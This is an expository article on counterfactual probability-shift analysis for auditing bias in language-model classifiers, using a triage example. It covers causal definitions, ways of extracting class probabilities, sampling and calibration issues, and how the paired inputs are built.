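# Counterfactual probability-shift analysis of language-model classifiers in safety-critical settings

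## What the method does and where it comes from

Counterfactual probability-shift analysis is a way of examining a language model that sorts texts into classes. An analyst changes one attribute in a text, leaves the rest unchanged, runs both versions through the model and compares the class probabilities. The comparison matters most where people use the class to make a decision about someone, such as how soon a patient sees a doctor.

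Take an invented triage note: "58-year-old man, chest tightness since this morning, sweating, no known heart disease, walked in." The hospital's model assigns each note a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-step scale on which level 1 means immediate life-saving care and level 5 means that the patient can safely wait. An analyst runs the note once as written and once with "man" changed to "woman". Suppose the model returns these probabilities:

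| ESI level | "man" | "woman" | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.48 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | +0.01 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The model is a *language-model classifier*, a language model that is fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) or only prompted, and whose output is one of a fixed set of classes. Each of the two middle columns is a *class distribution*, the probabilities the classifier gives to all its classes for one input, which sum to one. The edit from "man" to "woman" is an *attribute swap*, which changes one attribute of an input and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. The last column is the *probability shift*, the class distribution after the swap minus the class distribution before it. Its entries always sum to zero, because the other levels together gain whatever probability level 2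 loses.

Sex is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic covered by anti-discrimination law or ethics. The same procedure works for a *contextual attribute*, meaning any other feature of the case or its wording. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) covers both, from race and insurance to whether an ambulance crew called ahead. It uses the neutral term "counterfactual sensitivity" for every shift and reserves "potential bias" for shifts that have no clinical justification. This distinction is sensible because nobody can tell from the numbers in the table above alone whether the model has made a mistake.

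A setting is safety-critical when a wrong class can cause serious harm. In such a setting, a small shift near a threshold can change who gets help. If the hospital acts only on the most probable class, the man in the example is a level 2 and the woman a level 3, so she waits longer with what may be a heart attack. If the probability of level 2 had instead dropped from 0.95 to 0.86, the shift would have been just as large, but she would still have been a level 2. Real deployments could work this way. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), which tested a language-model classifier on UK police incident logs, describes the simplest deployment as running each narrative once and accepting the label. Attributes also seem to have the most influence in borderline cases. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), the effects were strongest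 for calls whose content does not settle the priority level, such as loitering, abandoned property or a domestic dispute without confirmed injury.

### The shift as a causal effect

Write f for the classifier, x for the original text and x′ for the text after the swap. The shift for one case is then

f(x′) − f(x).

Since f returns a probability for each class, the difference is a list of numbers, one per class, as in the last column of the table. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference the empirical individual causal concept effect. The "concept" C is the attribute, here the patient's sex, which has the value c ("man") in x and c′ ("woman") in x′. Both texts must come from the same state of affairs u, meaning the same patient apart from sex, with the same symptoms, on the same morning.

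The word "empirical" marks a gap between what an analyst computes and the quantity of interest, which is

E[ f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u) ] − f(x).

Here X is the text as a random quantity, U is the state of affairs, and E is an average over all the texts that the situation could have produced. A nurse could have written up the same woman's case in many ways, and the ideal effect averages over all these possible notes. A single edited note is one draw from them. The operator do(…), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that someone sets the attribute from outside, as an experimenter would, rather than selecting cases that already had that value.

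Averaging over a population gives the causal concept effect,

E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ],

and with n pairs of texts the analyst estimates it as (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)], where i runs over the pairs. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, liken the individual and the average version to the individual and average treatment effects of medical statistics, with the concept as the treatment and the model's prediction as the outcome. The average keeps its signs. If half the notes move by +0.09 and half by −0.09, it is zero, even though the swap affected every patient.

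An intervention is needed even when a hospital has thousands of notes about men and thousands about women, because the two sets differ in more than sex. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the average effect for image classifiers, demonstrates the problem with a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. When the researchers recoloured a bar and changed nothing else, the prediction stayed the same, so the causal effect of colour was zero. A correlation-based explanation method nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0. Comparing the average output on red bars with the average output on green ones would also have wrongly suggested that colour mattered, since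 most red bars are horizontal. Comparing a triage model's average output for men and for women is misleading in the same way if the men in the data arrive with different complaints.

Classifiers have an advantage over the usual subjects of causal research because an analyst can run them on any number of versions of the same note, whereas no patient can go through the same visit once as a man and once as a woman. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) relates the remaining difficulty to the "fundamental problem of causal inference", since the network can be fully inspected but the true counterfactual input is never observed. If a nurse wrote a note about a man, the note they would have written about a woman does not exist. The analyst has to invent it, and the reliability of the probability shift f(x′) − f(x) depends on how well they do so.

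### Relatives that share the word "counterfactual"

The term "counterfactual" has many uses in AI, as Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, point out, and the explanation method that most often goes by that name works in the opposite direction from an attribute swap. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, imagine a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such a statement, they fix the outcome they want, y′, and search for the nearest input that produces it. For a given weight λ they minimise, over candidate inputs x′,

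λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second, a distance d, penalises straying from the original. The search increases λ until the score is close enough to y′, and its result is the edit. In a probability-shift analysis, the analyst chooses the edit beforehand and measures how much the output changes, if at all.

This matters when testing for discrimination. Wachter and colleagues tried their search on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score. For one Black student with an exam score of 28.0, the nearest input with an average predicted grade had a score of 33.5 and a different race. For white students, the search changed only the exam score, so their explanations would not mention race even though the network used it as an input. Wachter and colleagues correctly conclude that an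 explanation that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Changing only race for every student would have measured the dependence directly.

*Counterfactual fairness* is a norm, and a shift is a measurement. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a predictor as fair if, for every person and every outcome y,

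P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Ŷ is the prediction, A the protected attribute, a the person's actual value of A, and a′ any other value A could take. X is everything else on record about the person, and U is the unobserved background factors. A←a′ means "had A been a′". The prediction should have the same distribution in the actual world as in a world where this person belonged to another group. Everything that depends on A also changes in that other world, so applying the definition requires a causal model of these dependencies.

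An example from Kusner and colleagues shows how much counterfactual fairness can differ from a plain swap test. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose an insurer prices policies on car colour alone. Swapping the race entry in a customer's file produces zero shift, because the model never uses that entry. But the model violates counterfactual fairness, because the customer might have driven a different car if they were of another race. Now suppose the insurer fits a linear model to race and colour together. Kusner and colleagues show that this model in effect recovers aggressiveness and satisfies their criterion, even though swapping race while holding the car fixed changes its prediction. A zero shift therefore does not establish counterfactual fairness,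 nor does a nonzero shift refute it, unless the edit also changes whatever the attribute affects.

A shift in probability tests counterfactual fairness only if the input has been altered in the right way. In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, Ceragioli and Primiero check counterfactual fairness by comparing two probabilities, and accept either strict equality or a difference below a threshold. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of 65,000. Changing only the gender entry leaves the income the same, but a woman with the same background would probably have had a different income, because gender affects job opportunities. The fairness test should therefore compare the original file with one that changes the income as well.

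Counterfactual probability-shift analysis is closest in spirit to the correspondence audit, an older method in which social scientists send employers or landlords matched applications that differ in one signal, often the applicant's name, and count the replies. Both methods change one attribute and compare the results, but the audit gives coarser evidence. Each employer answers yes or no, and a second near-identical application to the same employer might arouse suspicion, so researchers usually have to infer discrimination from reply rates across many recipients. With a classifier, the analyst can run both versions of one case and compare the probabilities, which can reveal a shift even where the decision stays the same. However, the audit records what real decision-makers did, while a shift in a triage model's output affects a patient only if the nurse or the software acts on it.

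### How the practice took shape

"Counterfactual probability-shift analysis" is a description, not the name of an established school, and no single paper founded the practice. By 2022 Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), could call the swap test for text classifiers "a common approach" without crediting an inventor. Its pieces came from fairness testing and from causal inference, within a few years of each other. (Minimal-edit explanations have a separate history, which Goethals and colleagues trace back to work on text by Martens and Provost in 2014.)

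Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran one of the earliest large-scale swap tests in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They used templates to write 8,640 sentences, varying only a name or another word that indicated gender or race, and ran them through 219 systems that had entered a shared competition. More than 75% of the systems tended to give higher intensity scores to sentences about one gender or race, and for some the difference reached 0.34. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes their corpus as one of the first built to look for such disparities.

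In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported an example that people still quote. A classifier that estimates whether an internet comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people from a discussion, gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. To measure the problem more generally, they swapped identity words in each comment and averaged the absolute change in the score. The average was 0.14 on short, non-toxic comments. Because they made only well-defined edits to words and did not claim to change anyone's identity, they avoided the dispute over whether race can be swapped at all.

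Two of their observations remain useful. The first is that some pairs should receive different scores. Unlike "That's so straight", "That's so gay" is a common insult, so a classifier that scores them the same has missed something. The second is that a classifier can still be bad after a shift is removed. When Garg and colleagues replaced every identity word with one neutral marker, the gay and straight sentences both scored 0.61. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would have flagged two harmless sentences where it had previously flagged one.

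Template sentences are tidier than real text. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) instead put different names into sentences that people had written. Changing the name should not affect a sentence's sentiment or toxicity score. In a sentiment model, however, the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same sentence averaged between 0.36 and 0.42, depending on the collection of texts. In a toxicity model, the average gap was just over 0.10.

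Meanwhile, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, extended the causal work from images to text by applying Goyal and colleagues' concept effect to the full class distribution of text classifiers. Their running example is a political commentary in which the politician discussed influences the writer's choice of adjectives. Deleting the adjectives removes some of the politician's effect, but comparing articles about different politicians also picks up differences in adjectives. In 2020 they judged it too hard to generate realistic counterfactual texts by machine and too expensive to have people write them in bulk. So they trained a second version of the model's internal representation to "forget" the concept, and compared predictions with and without it. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), among others, continued this line of work in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual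 Representations*. They edit the representation directly and mention cases where no plausible text would carry the changed attribute.

Better language models removed much of the original obstacle, and an attribute swap no longer had to be a single word from a list. Fryer and colleagues had a language model rewrite real comments following instructions such as "make this not about Muslims", and human raters checked the results.

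Current audits in medicine and policing mostly still use the simple version. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, the main test changes a patient's gender and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies constant. The dispatch audit inserts a single demographic signal into an otherwise identical emergency call. *EQUITRIAGE* credits its design to Kusner and colleagues, but the design is much closer to the word swaps of Garg and colleagues because it holds all clinical content fixed. Under Kusner's definition, a patient's medical history could have changed along with their sex.

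## Reading class probabilities from a language model

The triage example assumed that the model returns a probability for each ESI level. Most language models return text, so an analyst has to extract the class probabilities. The usual methods measure different quantities, so the same attribute swap can produce a different shift under each.

### Classification heads and label tokens

The simplest case is a fine-tuned model with a *classification head*, a final layer that gives one score per class instead of predicting words. If z_k(x) is the score, or *logit*, for class k on text x, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

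p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x)).

One forward pass gives the whole distribution, which assigns probability only to the permitted classes. With the usual training objective, the classification head learns to estimate how often the training data's annotators gave each class to texts like x.

A prompted model has no such head. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes this as classification with a very large number of classes, about 200,000 for GPT-5. To get a distribution over five ESI levels, the analyst ends the prompt where the answer should begin, looks up the probabilities of the five label tokens and rescales them:

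p_k(x) = P(ℓ_k | x) / Σ_j P(ℓ_j | x),

where ℓ_k is the label token for class k. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, a benchmark of about 92,000 decision questions, read 13 open models in this way. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, used the two-label version. They compared the logits for "Yes" and "No" on matched pairs of safe and unsafe inputs.

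Some labels, such as "non-urgent", take several tokens. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) handles them by adding up log-probabilities,

L(k | x) = Σ_t log P(ℓ_k,t | x, ℓ_k,1, …, ℓ_k,t−1),

where ℓ_k,t is the t-th token of label k, and then applying the softmax to the totals. The results sum to one, but longer labels remain at a disadvantage because every extra token multiplies in another factor of at most one. Single-digit labels avoid the problem.

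Rescaling also discards the total probability that the model gave to the five digits. Suppose this total is 0.98 for the man's note but only 0.30 for the woman's, because there the model is more likely to open with a sentence of explanation. After rescaling, both distributions sum to one and the difference is lost. Analysts should therefore record the total, which is the denominator in the rescaling, for both versions. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) wrote four prompts and kept, for each model, the one that gave the label tokens the highest total probability.

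### How label probabilities mislead

A label can have several spellings, and a swap can move probability between them without changing the answer. Take these invented first-token probabilities:

| First token | "man" | "woman" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "2" | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "Two" | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "3" | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An analyst who reads only the digits' probabilities finds that level 2 drops from 0.56 to 0.51. Adding the probability of "Two" to that of "2" before rescaling gives 0.57 for both notes, so the apparent shift came only from a change in spelling. Forcing the model to output a digit does not help, since that rescales the digits' probabilities in the same way.

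The order of the options also affects the probabilities. Müller and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour certain label positions in multiple-choice questions. Because both versions of a note go through the same prompt, this preference partly cancels when they are compared, but it can still shrink the measured shift. Suppose the preference adds a constant to the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p)) of level 2, raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.95. A swap that would have lowered the probability from 0.50 to 0.40 now lowers it from 0.95 to 0.93. Analysts can run every pair with the options in several orders and average the results.

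A third problem is that the first token and the written answer can disagree. If a model usually opens with "Based on the vital signs", the digits share only the remaining probability at that position, and their ranking of the levels may differ from the answer that follows. Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, found a related disagreement with whole sentences. They gave models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts, along with a persona that varied by race, age and US county. Every model chose the most passive response when given a list of ten. Myers and Gao then computed how likely each model was to produce pacifist, non-violent and violent responses prewritten by people, and paraphrases of them. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model, the violent responses were the most likely 77% of the time.

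Myers and Gao take this as evidence of hidden violent tendencies. But it may only reflect the fact that a sentence's likelihood depends on its length and wording as well as its meaning. Averaging over paraphrases removes only some of that effect. Either way, the likelihoods did not predict which option the model would choose. An analyst planning to use label probabilities should first have the model write out its answers to a sample of notes and count how often the written class matches the most probable label. If the two often differ, the written answers are the better basis for analysis, because the hospital acts on those.

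### Closed interfaces and stated probabilities

Commercial models often expose only part of the token distribution, or none of it. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash return only the 20 most probable tokens. Twenty tokens are usually enough for five ESI levels, and a label missing from the list can be no more probable than the twentieth token. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, offers no log-probabilities and no way to turn its reasoning off. Access can also depend on settings. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got confidence scores for classification labels with reasoning turned off, but received an empty list after turning on structured output, which forces answers into a fixed format. Many deployed classifiers would rely on structured output.

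When token probabilities are unavailable, an analyst can ask the model to write a probability for each class. Chen and colleagues did this with seven closed models, counting any missing option as zero and dividing each stated value by the sum of the values. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses stated probabilities for reasoning models and token probabilities for the rest. A stated probability is generated text and may not match how often the model would assign that class.

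The evidence on the quality of stated probabilities is mixed. Müller and colleagues asked models how likely their own answers were to be correct. The replies clustered on a few high values, and in instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions) they showed no correlation with accuracy. In *System1-Arena*, by contrast, the probabilities that Claude Opus 5.5 stated were the most accurate of any model's. Clustering makes small shifts especially hard to measure. If a model only writes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, a change of 0.03 will appear as either 0 or 0.1.

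Some vendors now sell interfaces that return a distribution over a given set of options without generating any text. OpenAI made its Decisions API, which runs GPT-6 Luna, generally available in October 2026. Such interfaces seem well suited to probability-shift analysis, but the same model can classify differently when it is used through another interface. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna was 38.3% accurate on subjective judgments through the Decisions API and 69.0% accurate when it wrote out its probabilities. An analyst who measures a shift through one interface may therefore learn little about a hospital system that uses the other.

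### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes an intermediate text, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it gives an answer. Immediately after the prompt, the next token is the beginning of that text, so the label tokens have almost no probability there. Once the reasoning is complete they have plenty, but only given the particular text that the model happened to write. The class distribution for the note itself averages over all the reasoning texts r that could have come in between:

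p_k(x) = Σ_r P(r | x) P(k | x, r).

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) give a more general version that starts from any point in the reasoning. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) likewise separates uncertainty about the answer to a query from uncertainty about it given one reasoning path. There are far too many possible texts to sum over, so the analyst has to sample them.

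Reading the label probability after only one reasoning text can produce a misleading shift. Suppose that 52% of the reasoning texts for the man's note lead to level 2 and 48% to level 3, each with a final label probability of 0.99. A single reading then gives a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 for level 2, although the average over texts is about 0.52. If the woman's note behaves similarly, comparing one reading of each note gives a shift of zero, +0.98 or −0.98, depending on which texts happen to be sampled.

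Real models often behave much like this. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its mean confidence in the chosen option rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, while its accuracy rose only from 70.2% to 75.6%. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked vision-language models to reason about and answer the same maths problems several times in one conversation. After one round, the probability of the answer tokens was close to one, although accuracy had not improved. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence scores based on token probabilities were above 0.8 whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement among sampled answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.75, but it was also only a limited guide to correctness.

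Müller and colleagues found this collapse in gpt-oss and Magistral but not in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, which weighed several options in their reasoning and kept the label probabilities spread out. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but could not test it. The result for Qwen3.8 suggests that a model's family does not guarantee spread-out probabilities. Even a spread-out distribution depends on the single reasoning text that preceded it.

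Researchers can still get a token distribution from these models. *Do Stop Me Now* inserts an empty reasoning block and reads the next token. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts the reasoning off at set points, prompts for an answer and reads its first token. This is useful for studying how an answer develops. But if a hospital lets its model reason in full, a probability shift measured on the truncated version describes a different classifier from the one the hospital uses.

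So the analyst runs each version of the note N times and counts the answers:

p̂_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[y_i = k],

where y_i is the class from run i and 1[…] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. If the final label probabilities are visible, averaging them over the runs is never noisier than counting. The gain is small when they are nearly all 0 or 1, and in the example above it reduces the variance by only 4%.

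The frequencies also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the model raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If two one-token labels have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, and at a temperature of zero the model always picks the first label. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers treats a model under different settings as effectively a different model, which is a good reason to sample at the setting the hospital uses.

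### What sampling costs

The standard error of a sampled frequency is √(p(1−p)/N). With 30 samples and p near 0.5, that is √(0.25/30), or about 0.09. Both versions contribute error to a shift, so its standard error is about √(0.5/N), which is 0.13 for 30 samples per version. The −0.09 shift in the triage example is smaller than this error, so 30 samples per version could not reliably detect it. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 0.5/0.02² = 1,250 samples per version, or 2,500 runs for one patient.

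For the short questions in *System1-Arena*, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.38 per 1,000 requests and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.14. At those prices, the 2,500 runs for one pair of notes cost about $26 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.36 with GPT-6 Luna, and 200 pairs cost about $5,200 and $72. Longer notes and longer reasoning would cost more. Probabilities far from one half need fewer samples, about 240 per version when p is near 0.05.

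Estimating the average shift over many patients takes far fewer samples per note than estimating each patient's shift, because sampling errors on different notes tend to cancel. With 125 pairs and only 10 samples per version, the sampling error of the average shift is 0.02, although real differences between patients add to the uncertainty. An analyst therefore often has enough samples to establish that a swap lowers the probability of level 2 on average, but not enough to measure the change for each patient.

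Beckers notes that a model is only approximately deterministic even at a temperature of zero. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the other requests a server is processing. Running the same text several times shows how large the effect is. Vendors also replace models without changing the name. OpenAI updated the model behind its "chat-latest" label on October 7, 2026, so anyone who ran the men's notes on October 6 and the women's on October 8 would have compared two models. Alternating between the men's and women's versions of the notes, on a fixed release of the model, avoids this problem.

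### Sharing the random draws

Much of the noise in a sampled shift arises because the two versions of a note receive different random numbers. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, propose reusing them. Their sampler picks the token t with the largest value of

log P(t) + U_t,

where each U_t is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution. This selects every token with exactly its probability. To ask what would have followed a different text, they change the text and keep the draws. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the sampler picks A. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same draws must pick A again, since A has gained relative to B. This property is called *counterfactual stability*.

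Sharing draws can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. For example, a classifier with two classes, "level 2" and "other", might give level 2 a probability of 0.52 for the man and 0.43 for the woman. Independent runs on the two notes disagree about half the time. With shared draws they disagree 9% of the time, always with level 2 for the man and "other" for the woman. The number of samples needed to estimate the difference in probability with a standard error of 0.02 falls from about 1,240 per version to about 205.

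Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, derive the general rule for comparing two models on the same prompt. If R and R′ are the two scores under shared draws, then

variance with independent draws = variance with shared draws + 2 Cov(R, R′).

Sharing draws helps whenever the scores tend to rise and fall together, and in their experiments it cut the number of samples by up to 75%. The same algebra holds when one model is run on two versions of a note. Reasoning weakens the effect because once the two reasoning texts diverge, the shared draws are applied to different words. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in a generated story, the text stayed the same at first but ended in a happy reunion instead of loss. The method also requires control of the sampler, which the most popular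 commercial models do not offer.

Chatzi and colleagues also used shared draws to look for bias. They had Llama 3 8B generate fictional census records, then changed the sex in each one and regenerated the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The original men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing the medians would have shown no difference.

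Beckers disputes that a counterfactual requires shared draws at all. Under what Beckers calls the "simple semantics", finding out what a model would have answered to another prompt means just running it on that prompt:

P*(Y* = y* | Y = y, X = x, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*).

Starred symbols refer to the counterfactual situation, X is the prompt and Y is the output. Under the simple semantics, the answer y that the model actually gave does not affect the counterfactual probability. The two views differ sharply about a single run. Suppose the two-class model has just put the man in level 2. With shared Gumbel draws, the probability that it would have put the woman there too is 0.43/0.52, or about 0.83. Under the simple semantics it is 0.43. One could also build a sampler that matches both class distributions exactly and never puts her in level 2 on such a run. Beckers uses a similar construction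 to argue that the counterfactual answer depends on details of the sampler that have nothing to do with the model's intended behaviour, and also objects that favouring outputs close to the original makes it harder to find the differences that an explanation needs. Chatzi and colleagues accept that counterfactual stability does not suit every application.

The dispute hardly matters for a probability shift. All of these samplers give level 2 a probability of 0.52 for the man and 0.43 for the woman, so the shift is −0.09, and sharing draws is a legitimate way to estimate it with fewer runs. It does matter for a complaint about one decision. If a sampling model has put a woman in level 3, we cannot tell from her class distributions alone whether it would have put her in level 2 on that occasion had the note said "man".

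### When calibration matters

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match real frequencies, so that when it gives level 2 a probability of 0.8, the case really is level 2 80% of the time. A classifier doesn't need to be calibrated for us to describe how it responds to a swap. If the probability of level 2 drops by 0.09 when "man" becomes "woman", the output has changed by that amount even if neither probability is accurate.

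Calibration matters when someone reads the shift as a change in the patient's actual risk or compares its size between models. Overconfidence enlarges shifts near 0.5 and shrinks them near 0 and 1. For example, if an overconfident copy of the triage model had log-odds three times as large, a shift from 0.52 to 0.43 in the original would become a shift from 0.56 to 0.30 in the copy, making the same swap look almost three times as serious. A shift from 0.90 to 0.87 in the original would become a shift of only 0.002 in the copy.

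Many current models are overconfident. Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning tends to push nearly all the probability onto one label, though Mistral's models were an exception. In *System1-Arena*, Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions. For such a model, a shift of 0.00 is weak evidence that an attribute has no influence, and the analyst should look at the logits before rounding.

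A good calibration score can also mislead. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A model that always gives its answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time scores perfectly, but a swap would never change the confidence of its answer. Of the four methods that Müller and colleagues tested on long answers, only agreement between repeated samples was well calibrated. They tested it on science and maths questions with known answers, whereas two experienced nurses may disagree about a triage level.

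Even a well-calibrated classifier can show a troubling probability shift. Hospitals usually check triage predictions against the levels that nurses assigned in the past. If those nurses underestimated the urgency of heart attacks in women, a classifier that matches their records will do the same.

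## Writing the altered inputs

Once an analyst can read a class distribution, they need pairs of texts to compare. For each pair, they must decide which attribute to change, which words will express it, what else stays the same and who makes the edit.

### The attribute and its wording

The choice of attribute depends on what the classifier's input contains and what ought to affect the decision. Sex appears in almost every triage note and should not change the triage level for most complaints, so a hospital has good reason to test it. Age is harder to test because it can be medically relevant. A 75-year-old with chest pain is at greater risk than a 25-year-old with the same complaint, so a probability shift of zero would be worrying.

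The plainest way to express an attribute is a stated label, such as "woman" or "Black". A label makes clear what changed, but real records may not contain one. Pronouns are less conspicuous but work only for gender. A first name is a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about an attribute without naming it. Names suit records that contain them and allow comparison with older audits of employers. But a name can also suggest a person's class or religion, and it can't indicate that a patient is homeless. For attributes that names can't convey, an analyst can describe an associated characteristic. For example, the benchmark *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) mentions wrinkles to signal old age.

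In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording matters. They sent three models 14.8 million questions about health care, salaries and the law, and signalled the asker's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a label. For each question, they measured how far the cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated the shifts from different cues across questions. Lists of Black-associated names with little overlap gave almost the same pattern (correlation about 0.99). Names and labels correlated at about 0.84, but African American dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49.

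Within a single type of cue, the shifts for Black and White askers correlated at about 0.98, so much of a cue's effect seems unrelated to the group it signals. For example, adding a line with the user's name changes the answer whichever name it is. The differences between groups also varied from cue to cue. On legal questions to GPT-5.2, Black askers appeared to get more favourable answers than White askers with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

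A null result can also depend on the cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications in hiring, lending and medical triage differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. This suggests that names had little effect in those tasks, but a stated label or a dialect might have had more. Analysts should express an attribute in at least two ways, starting with how it appears in the real records.

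### Who or what makes the edit

The simplest method uses a word list to replace "man" with "woman", "he" with "she" and so on. Anyone can repeat the edit exactly, but it misses any reference that isn't on the list. With a template, the analyst writes the whole text and leaves a slot for the attribute, so nothing else can differ, but template sentences rarely look like real input. Editing by hand handles context best, but it is slow and expensive. A language model can rewrite thousands of real notes and adjust several references at once, though it may also make unrequested changes.

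Fryer and colleagues compared some of these methods on 200 internet comments that mention Islam, aiming to remove the reference and leave the rest intact. Replacing keywords with Christian equivalents produced a good counterfactual for 84.5% of the comments, compared with 62.3% for rewriting with the language model LaMDA and 33% for deleting the keywords. Replacement lost its advantage on comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, where both it and rewriting succeeded between a third and half of the time. LaMDA often left traces of the attribute behind, but it dates from 2022, and current models would presumably do better.

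In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model change the patient's sex in triage notes from hospitals in Bordeaux and Boston. Two annotators independently checked 500 French and 250 American pairs. They rated none as failures and disagreed on eight, each time about whether the edit was complete.

A pair can pass such a review and still differ in more than sex. The Bordeaux records gave the patient's sex in both a data field and the nurse's free text. Guerra-Adames and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to imitate the nurses' decisions and tested the field and the text separately. When they dropped the field and rewrote only the text, predictions moved mostly in the same direction whether the note went from male to female or from female to male. An effect of sex should reverse when the edit is reversed,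 so the rewriting itself may have affected the classifier, for instance by tidying up a nurse's abbreviations. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when the input had no text and only the data field was edited, predictions still moved the same way whichever way the sex was changed, though by less. Still, an analyst who uses a language model for the edits should have it rewrite both versions, so that both are in the model's prose.

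### A worked case

Young and Matthews built the pairs for *EQUITRIAGE* from a database of about 425,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They wrote 9,368 short case descriptions by filling a template with each patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs, history and medications. The records contain no names, so they added first names from a pool of 20 for each combination of sex and race. The swap changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "DeShawn, 59-year-old male". Both names came from pools for Black patients, because a name from a pool for another race would have changed the patient's apparent race as well.

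Some patients have no plausible counterpart of the other sex. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric visits from the start and did not pair another 22 cases, which involved pregnancy or testicular, ovarian, prostate or cervical complaints, leaving 9,346 pairs. They balanced the sample across the five ESI levels and eight types of complaint, so level 1 made up 16.8% of cases, compared with 5.9% in the hospital. The results therefore do not translate directly into rates for real patients.

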